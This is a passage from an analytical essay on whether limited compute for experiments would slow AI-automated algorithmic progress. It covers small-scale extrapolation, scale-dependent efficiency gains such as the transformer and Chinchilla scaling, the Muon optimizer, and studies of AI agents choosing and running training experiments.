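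Published growth rates support the claim that near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of such experiments the world's chips could support would have fallen roughly 7- to 60-fold. This estimate is rough because the figure for chips covers only recent years.

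Such a fall would be hard to reconcile with strong complementarity. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, a sevenfold fall in experiments would have left research output about a fifth lower than at the start, even with an unlimited number of researchers. If σ were zero, output would have fallen sevenfold.

But a company learns mainly from its own experiments, so the world's supply of chips may be the wrong measure. OpenAI could probably run more near-frontier experiments in 2025 than in 2024, and according to Epoch AI it committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. A company whose compute for experiments grows as fast as the compute for its training runs can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the worldwide number falls. The worldwide number mattered more when companies published most of their methods and could learn from one another's results.

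Leading AI companies also increased their staff 2- to 3-fold a year in the early 2020s, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the number of experiments stayed constant, ten times as many researchers would raise research output about 2.4-fold at ρ = −0.4. A sceptic can therefore argue that algorithms kept improving because each company ran about as many near-frontier experiments as before and put more thought into each one.

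This could explain a few years of steady progress, but hardly ten. Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires more and more research. Tripling efficiency every year for a decade raises it about 59,000-fold. With r at 2 (λ = 1 and φ = 0.5), research output would have had to grow about 240-fold to sustain this. But with a fixed number of experiments and ρ at −0.4, research output could have grown at most about sixfold.

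If researchers learned to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller runs, the number of informative experiments could have grown even though the ratio of experiment compute to training compute did not. But a sceptic who argues this concedes that experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest models.

Another possible explanation is that larger training runs produced some of the progress credited to research. This is more favourable to the sceptic, because such progress would stop if the supply of chips were fixed. Davidson's argument is therefore strong evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which x never changes and labour can barely replace experiments, but much weaker evidence about how quickly software would improve once training runs stopped growing.

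### If researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs

Whitfill and Wu point out that if x is constant, its size does not affect whether progress explodes. A company with an x of 1,000 can run ten times as many experiments as one with an x of 100 and will probably progress faster. But neither number grows as algorithms improve, so both companies eventually reach a ceiling if σ is below 1.

Davidson's other answer to the near-frontier objection is that x may rise, because researchers might extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Suppose that x grows in proportion to A^η, where η measures how quickly extrapolation improves as algorithms do. The number of experiments then also grows in proportion to A^η, while the number of researchers grows in proportion to A. If η and σ are both below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and research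 output grows only as fast as they do. In the long run, dA/dt is then proportional to A^(φ+ηλ), and progress keeps accelerating if φ + ηλ is above 1. This is the same as

η × r > 1

If r is 2, x has to more than double each time efficiency quadruples. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r for AI research from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.2, x has to more than triple each time. If η is 1, the condition becomes r > 1, the same as when researchers could keep testing ideas on models of a fixed capability.

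The table applies this to the company with 6,000 experiments a year. As in the earlier worked example, ρ is −0.4, the weights are equal, r is 2, and automation first gives the company 100 times today's research labour. Progress then runs at 3.9 times today's pace. The rows show what happens after a further 100-fold gain in efficiency.

| Change in x | Size of an experiment | Experiments a year | Research output, in multiples of today's | Pace of progress, in multiples of today's |
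|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000 | 3,000 chip-days | 6,000 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Rises 10-fold | 300 chip-days | 60,000 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Rises 100-fold | 30 chip-days | 600,000 | 392 | 39 |

In the middle row, η is 0.5, so η × r is exactly 1. Progress would speed up a little at first but never exceed about six times today's pace.

It is hard to estimate η. Automated researchers could work extensively on predicting large runs from small ones, and progress on this problem would reduce the compute needed for all their other experiments. But they can check their predictions only by comparing small runs with large ones. The main training runs provide some of these comparisons without using extra compute, but each takes three months, so there are only four a year, regardless of the number of researchers. There must also be some limit to x, since a model can become too small to show the behaviour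 that researchers want to study.

Chan and colleagues reviewed the question in September 2026 and called the evidence mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that efficiency gains alone do not change this. The only data they cite for this are Whitfill and Wu's, so their conclusion depends on the same constant ratio. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already sometimes extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it. They also mention approaches to AI that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

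In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list experiments among several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies could collect better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if the company varied the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To test the near-frontier argument, a survey would have to ask about doubled compute twice, once with the main training run unchanged and once with it doubled too. If only near-frontier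 experiments are informative and x is fixed, the extra compute should speed up algorithmic progress in the first case but not in the second.

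## Whether better algorithms can be found with small experiments

AI researchers already use small training runs to decide which ideas to try in large ones, because a large run can occupy a data centre for months. If they could choose just as well with runs a hundredth the size of today's tests, a fixed stock of chips would support a hundred times as many tests, and the factor x in the near-frontier argument would also rise a hundredfold. How far the tests can shrink depends on how often results from small models fail to hold for large ones.

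### Testing a change on a series of growing models

Language models improve with scale in a regular way, which researchers describe with scaling laws. The simplest kind predicts a model's loss L from its training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations:

L = L₀ + bC^(−α)

No model can predict text perfectly, and L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Researchers find b and α by fitting the curve to models they have trained. For small transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, Gundlach and colleagues put L₀ at 1.9, b at 86.2 and α at 0.093. With these values, a training run of 10¹⁶ operations gives a loss of about 4.7, one of 10¹⁷ about 4.2 and one of 10¹⁸ about 3.7. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above 1.9.

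To test a change, a laboratory trains models of several sizes with and without it, then compares the two curves of performance against model size. Changes that still help at the largest of these sizes go on to bigger tests, and a few reach the main training run. The small models take very little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that if a model's training text grows in proportion to its size, compute grows with the square of the size. One run with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

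In reinforcement learning, researchers can lengthen the runs instead of enlarging the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) first tested each change for about 4,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. It then combined the best changes, trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, and checked whether the first half of the run predicted the second.

### Improvements that small tests misjudge

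Suppose a laboratory has two new training methods. The first needs half as much compute as the old method at every scale. The second needs 25% more in runs of 10¹⁸ operations, but the ratio of the old method's compute to its own grows 1.5-fold each time compute grows tenfold. The table shows this ratio, called the efficiency gain, for both methods.

| Compute of the old method | Gain from the first method | Gain from the second method |
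|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 2 | 4.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 9.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 21 |

The second method is a scale-dependent improvement. A lab that tested only at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it, even though it is ten times better than the first at 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

A series of tests could avoid this mistake. The second method's gains are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, which is a clear trend. The laboratory can measure the trend badly and still choose correctly. If it estimates the growth at 1.4-fold or 1.6-fold per step, it predicts a gain of about 14 or 30 at 10²⁶ instead of 21. So small experiments can be useful even when benefits depend on scale. They fail if the trend is too faint to measure, or if it changes at a scale the laboratory lacks the computing power to test.

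### Where past efficiency gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to improvements that depend on scale. They published their paper in November 2025, and the figures here come from a 2026 revision.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that undo one change at a time. They replaced single components of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range) to an earlier point in each layer. Changing the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) from the older SGD to AdamW, the usual one today, gave 1.67-fold. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave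 1.17-fold.

The separate gains from four changes to the transformer multiply to a 3.55-fold improvement in efficiency, but together the changes made it only 1.33 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a new model than in the one it came from. Altogether, the modern transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each token) bring the total gain to about 76-fold.

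Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve with scale at almost the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 save roughly the same share of compute at every size. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolating the curves gives 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

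The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised growing the model much faster than the text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after their model. The two approaches perform similarly at the scales Kaplan had tested, but the gap between them grows at larger scales.

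At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain since LSTMs, or about 11.7 doublings. The transformer contributed 352-fold (8.5 doublings), Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold (1.9 doublings) and everything else 2.6-fold (1.4 doublings). The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the doublings. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress since 2012 may amount to about 20-fold, less than chips improved in a decade.

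These figures are extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformers used roughly 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²². If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Better tuning could also change the LSTM's exponent, since few people have studied how LSTMs scale. But the estimated share of scale-dependent changes may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger and still growing gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

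Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress in small models. They combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Efficiency rose about 1.57-fold a year. Measured in doublings, that is roughly half the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han think their results undervalue the work on models, because much of it made very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs don't have these problems.

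Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would also limit discovery, because a change that looks modest in small models may be transformative in large ones, and researchers need a lot of compute to find out. This is plausible, but the transformer is a poor example. In their experiments, it was already 7.9 times better than the LSTM in models small enough for anyone to train. A small test would have greatly understated the transformer's value, but researchers would still have adopted it.

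Chinchilla scaling is a better example. Small runs led Kaplan and colleagues to give the wrong advice, and developers spent about two years training models that were too large for the amount of text they used. But later researchers traced much of the error to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how slowly to raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the start of training, so more careful small experiments might have given the right answer.

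### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers needed for their experiments. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could confirm the result without training a model. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

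Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that a cap alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute that researchers used grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations. But the largest training runs have grown faster, so the experiments have become smaller relative to them. This suggests that x has been rising, though researchers may have used whatever hardware they had, and Barnett's data are weak evidence of how much they needed.

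Barnett's figures understate the total compute behind a discovery. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovation built on, and later work that showed it still helped in large models. The last omission matters most here. Researchers proposed the transformer after a few small runs, but others then used far more compute to find out how well it scaled. Barnett also had to leave out innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

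*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, it estimates gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. The innovations it classes as compute-independent have gains below twofold, such as 1.67-fold for layer normalization and 1.7-fold for rotary embeddings, the newer way of encoding word order.

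They also trained models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. The table shows the efficiency gain over a model with none of the changes. The two compute-dependent changes, multi-query attention and sparse attention, reduce the work a transformer does to relate words to one another.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
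| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the above, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take these results to confirm their classification, but the evidence is weak. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. The first two rows are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In the larger model, both kinds of attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The two model sizes are also too close together to establish a trend.

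Henry Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed what it might mean for a software intelligence explosion in an Epoch AI newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That share is too high if gains multiply. When gains are counted in doublings, the paper's estimates give a share of 86% to 89%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure. This is a weak independent check because the transformer dominates both totals.

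Readers of the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected to the claim about development. One pointed out that researchers had first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly seven orders of magnitude smaller than the largest runs of 2025. Sanderson and colleagues' own figure of a 20-fold gain from the transformer comes from a model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 can perform in a few hours. The commenter argued that researchers only need to predict from small runs what will work at large scale, and that this can be possible even when an improvement helps more there.

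This objection refutes the claim that the largest advances could not have come from small experiments, but it doesn't show how many equally good ideas looked useless in small runs. Davidson had also argued that algorithms kept improving even as near-frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson reasonably replies that a leading company's "small" experiments may now run on hundreds of H100s. Such a company may seldom need a full-size run, but it still needs a lot of compute.

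### Muon, from a speed contest to trillions of tokens

The optimizer Muon is a recent example of a valuable algorithm found through small-scale testing. AdamW, the standard optimizer for most of the past decade, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and evens out each adjustment so that no single direction dominates. Keller Jordan and others developed it in a contest to train a small model like GPT-2 as fast as possible. According to the project's page, *Muon optimizer*, Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35.

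Muon was found in a contest that hobbyists could enter, and large developers then used it for some of their most expensive training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, a Chinese model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

It is less clear that the contest showed how much Muon would help. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one carefully. AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much training as the best alternatives, including Muon, in models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much in models with 1.2 billion. Many earlier papers had claimed a twofold gain. Wen and colleagues attribute much of that gain to badly tuned baselines, since adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed on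 a widely copied recipe.

Other researchers disagree about the trend. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs about half as many operations as AdamW at every size tested, with a slightly larger saving in bigger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds only about a 10% gain for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20% to 30% for a modified version. The modified version still had a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though that comparison is less reliable than the smaller ones because its settings were chosen by hand.

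The choice of what to measure can also reverse which algorithm looks better. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data. But in small language models, AdamW reached a given loss sooner, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that a better implementation can cut this overhead to less than 10%. A laboratory that compared only training times in a small, unoptimised test might have rejected Muon.

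Muon, the optimizer found through the contest, does improve training, but the size of the benefit is still in dispute. The Kimi team tested Muon on larger models and later used a variant of it for Kimi K2. The contest let people search for a better optimizer with little compute, but the result still had to be checked at scale.

### Why forecasting GPT-4 was easier than ranking algorithms

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration that small training runs can be used to predict the results of large ones. Before it finished training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, it predicted some aspects of the model's performance from runs that used no more than a thousandth of the compute. A commenter on LessWrong cites this as proof that researchers can extrapolate many advances from much smaller scales.

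But OpenAI was forecasting the result of a recipe it had already chosen, so it could fit one curve to small models trained the same way and extend it. To choose between two recipes, a company has to predict which curve will be lower at a scale it has not tried, and the gap between the curves may be smaller than the error in either forecast.

Under the scaling law, the difference in loss between two methods can be small. With α at 0.093, a method that doubles efficiency lowers the part of the loss above L₀ by about 6%, and a 10% gain in efficiency lowers it by less than 1%. A forecast that is off by 2% would be excellent for deciding whether a training run is worth paying for, but it corresponds to an error of about 24% in efficiency, which is enough to hide most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured in later transformers. Errors that affect both curves equally cancel out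 in a comparison, but errors from tuning one method better than the other do not.

To study the tuning problem, Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Good combinations were rarer in smaller models. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size, the scaling law didn't appear. It was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Lourie and colleagues therefore blame insufficient tuning for the common belief that small experiments are unreliable.

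Long extrapolations remain unreliable even with their remedy. When they fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because the estimates of L₀ varied greatly. At a large enough scale, a comparison of two methods depends almost entirely on these unreliable estimates.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on where to put the normalization step, a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. They did hundreds of runs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much computing power as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The newer position, which is earlier and now standard, was easier to tune and performed better at the sizes they tested. However, the curves predicted that the older position would eventually do better if each method had its own L₀, and that the newer one would stay ahead if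 both had the same L₀. They chose the newer position on the evidence as a whole. They already knew the accepted answer, so this did not test how well the method would work on a new idea.

Other researchers have found rankings that reverse between sizes:

- In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters did better when they saw the same text 36 times than when they saw it 24 times, and models with 80 million did worse.
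- *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes text collections that look better than their rivals in models with 150 million parameters and worse in models with a billion.
- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight methods for the later stages of training in about 240 runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and finds that the best method depends on the size of the model and on the task.

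The reversals involving text are a particular problem for small-scale research. Lourie and colleagues compare models by their loss because models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have about the same abilities. This doesn't hold when the training data differ, so they restrict their method to changes in the model. Yet better data produced most of the gain that Patel and Han measured. Researchers comparing training data have to use benchmarks of ability instead, and scores on many benchmarks change erratically with scale. An earlier study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled predictably.

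### If the largest training runs stop growing

All this evidence comes from years in which the largest training runs kept growing. If a fixed stock of chips held them at, say, 10²⁷ operations, developers would lose the gains that come from using existing algorithms at new scales. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate these gains with a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in using more compute each year. The models become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary transformers. On a fixed amount of compute, the gain over LSTMs would also stop growing, which supports Eth and Davidson's decision to lower their guess for r.

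Forethought estimates the size of this effect using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the transformer.

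This doesn't show that progress at a constant 10²⁷ operations would be equally slow. People have had many years to look for ideas that work in small models, but little time to test ideas that help only in the largest ones. Forethought imagines that each new scale opens up a new pool of possible improvements, and thinks this scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either more or less likely. If growth stopped today, researchers would still have the newest pool to explore. But nobody knows how many improvements it contains, and finding them would take large experiments if they don't show up in small ones.

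Studies of past innovations can't show how often small tests reject ideas that would work in large models, because they include only ideas that somebody kept, such as those used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. A company could estimate how many such ideas it misses by testing a random sample of the ideas it rejected at a much larger scale. Barnett's caps can't show this, because he counts the known innovations that researchers would have had enough computing power to develop, whether or not small tests would have led anyone to use them.

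A fixed maximum scale would make it easier to extrapolate from small experiments. Companies have so far had to extrapolate to scales at which nobody had trained a model. If every main run used 10²⁷ operations, a company could repeatedly check how well its tests at 10²³ had predicted the outcome, and correct its methods. It would learn slowly, because each main run combines many changes and gives little information about any one of them.

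## How better choice and design of experiments saves compute

Most research ideas fail, and a failed test occupies as many chips as a successful one. So even if useful experiments cannot get smaller, a company can learn more from each chip-hour by running fewer tests that fail. Suppose one idea in 20 works and testing an idea takes one full run. A company that picks ideas at random then needs an average of 20 runs for each success.

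Now suppose automated researchers screen the ideas before running any experiments, keeping 77% of the good ones and rejecting 77% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, the company tests about 26 and finds about 4 that work, so each success takes 6.7 runs. It loses almost a quarter of its good ideas, but the researchers can easily supply more. If they can also recognise a failing idea after a fifth of its run and stop there, each success takes about as much compute as 2.1 full runs.

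| How the company tests its ideas | Compute per success, in full runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| It runs every test to the end | 20 | none |
| It screens ideas first | 6.7 | 3-fold |
| It stops failures after a fifth of the run | 4.8 | 4.2-fold |
| It does both | 2.1 | 9.4-fold |
| It knows in advance which ideas work | 1 | 20-fold |

Together, the two savings reduce compute use by less than a factor of 12.6 (3 × 4.2), because screening leaves fewer failures to stop. Even perfect foresight would reduce it by at most a factor of 20, because the company still has to run the test that succeeds. If good ideas become rarer, foresight saves more, but the extra saving only offsets the compute that the additional failures would have used.

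In the CES function, a ninefold saving raises the ceiling on what extra labour can contribute ninefold, but it does so only once.

### Predicting which ideas will work

The 77% in the example comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, though they measured something slightly different. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked language models which had done better on the same benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, and more advanced models such as o3 did no better than guessing. But after being trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, GPT-4.1 got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

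Experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Forty-five pairs is a small sample for concluding that the system beats experts. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 60%.

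The system scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas, so its accuracy on new research may be nearer 64% than 77%. At 64% accuracy, screening in the worked example reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7. Choosing the better of two published ideas is also different from picking out the one idea in 20 that works, because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed outright.

Later work has made such predictions more practical and reduced the compute they need. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models that match or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas, but does not test whether a shortlist made this way improves research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this using records of 2,653 experiments in nine set-ups. They gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions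 of 16 possible changes to a training recipe, had it choose three to run, and checked how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16.

One set-up was pretraining a 100-million-parameter model, scored in bits per byte (a measure similar to loss). Three random choices fell short by 0.0132 on average, and Claude's choices by 0.0028. When Claude could also read the results of 320 earlier experiments, the shortfall was 0.0007. The company could therefore have found almost all of the available gain with less than a fifth of the tests. The benefit was smaller when the goal was to make a finished model run faster. There, even with earlier results to read, Claude's shortfall was about three-fifths of the shortfall from random choice.

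Wang and colleagues found that giving a model earlier results improved its ranking of possible changes much more than having it reason longer. They scored how well the model's ranking agreed with the true ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. Without earlier results, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65. With the results, the model scored 0.89 even at the lowest effort. The weakest of 13 models with the results also did better than the strongest without them.

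Earlier results help a model choose better experiments, but producing them takes compute. In a longer test, a model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds. Starting with 244 earlier results raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, but producing those results had taken about ten times as many experiments as the test itself. A large company already has such records from its own research. A million new researchers with only their own reasoning to go on would choose experiments less well.

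Nearly all of these set-ups use very small models. They show that AI can predict the outcome of a small test, but they don't show whether the small test predicts what will work in a large model.

### Bugs, early stopping and old results

The most a company can gain by removing bugs depends on how much chip time it loses to them. If a tenth of its chip time goes to runs that crash or contain a mistake, catching every mistake beforehand lets it run 11% more experiments. If half does, the company can run twice as many. Some mistakes do more harm than wasting a run, because they produce a plausible but wrong result that leads a researcher to abandon a good idea.

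Companies already use AI for this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol to debug and optimise training systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* also describes agents fixing research infrastructure. Neither gives a measured saving in compute, so any figure would be a guess.

Stopping failed runs early can save more compute, as the example shows, but only if early results predict final ones. Training procedures usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and a model can improve a lot then, so a method that looks worse halfway through a run may finish ahead.

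AI agents have made this mistake. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked for two weeks on the optimizer for a small GPT model. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down. Both agents also sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and so gave up on promising directions too soon. For example, they dropped an optimizer called SOAP in the first round, but a version of it later became part of both agents' best recipes.

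Old results can replace some new experiments, but only when the conditions are similar enough. Wang and colleagues tested whether results from four pretraining set-ups helped Claude choose experiments in a fifth. On average, the earlier results halved Claude's shortfall, but in one of the five cases they didn't help. In another, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the optimizer Muon would improve training, because similar changes had done so elsewhere. But the new set-up already used Muon, and the variant made training worse. Claude had predicted this without any earlier results.

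Researchers also have to notice that an old result is relevant. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Codex tried one variant of Muon but did not try a second, nearly identical one until 74 hours later. Neither agent in the experiment reliably checked for new public results after starting. Better record-keeping could fix this fairly easily, but old results become less useful as training recipes change.

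### Faster code and cheaper kinds of research

Faster code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips without knowing which ideas are good, but the chips' maximum speed limits the gain. If training code uses 40% of that speed, better code can make training at most 2.5 times faster, unless someone also finds a way to do less arithmetic.

AI systems have produced their clearest measured gains in speeding up code, such as Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's standard exercise. But an exercise that starts from slow code leaves far more room for improvement than a company's own well-optimised programs do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with help from one of two models, assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match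 what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot measured savings in people's time, so it does not directly show how much chip time a better model saves.

A company can also shift its research towards work that needs less compute, such as writing prompts, building the tools around a model, and fine-tuning. Dividing the chip time in Wang and colleagues' records by the number of experiments shows how much the chip time per experiment varies.

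| Kind of experiment | Model | H100-hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Making a finished model run faster | Google's Gemma-4-E4B | 16 |
| Pretraining | Six small models, with 100 to 190 million parameters | 18 to 117 |
| Teaching mathematics by distillation | 1.7 billion parameters | 37 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 7 billion parameters | 407 |

Reinforcement learning on the largest model took several times as much compute as pretraining a small one, so it uses little compute only when compared with pretraining a model of the same size. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take roughly 30,000 H100-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, about 70 times as much as one of these experiments. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute can therefore run many more experiments by fine-tuning models than by pretraining them, which is useful as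 long as fine-tuning keeps producing improvements.

### METR's NanoGPT study

These savings overlap and depend on judgement, so it helps to see what agents do with a real budget. In July 2026 METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where people found Muon. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100s. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

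METR first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI system's estimates for all recent records, corrected for its tendency to guess too low, gave a similar 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500. METR warns that this estimate could be far off, partly because it leaves out earlier research that the contributors drew on.

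Each agent then started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including its own running costs and GPU time. METR looked for the budget at which people would have achieved the same speed-up as the agent, which it calls the agent's expenditure horizon. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a speed-up costs when people do the work. If a 1% speed-up really costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

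Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Much of this follows from the set-up, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that agents rely on compute instead of thought. METR gave each agent continuous access to four machines with eight H100s each and encouraged it to keep going. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, keeping 32 H100s busy for five days costs about $5,800 to $11,500, which is most of the budget or more. METR thinks the arrangement was inefficient.

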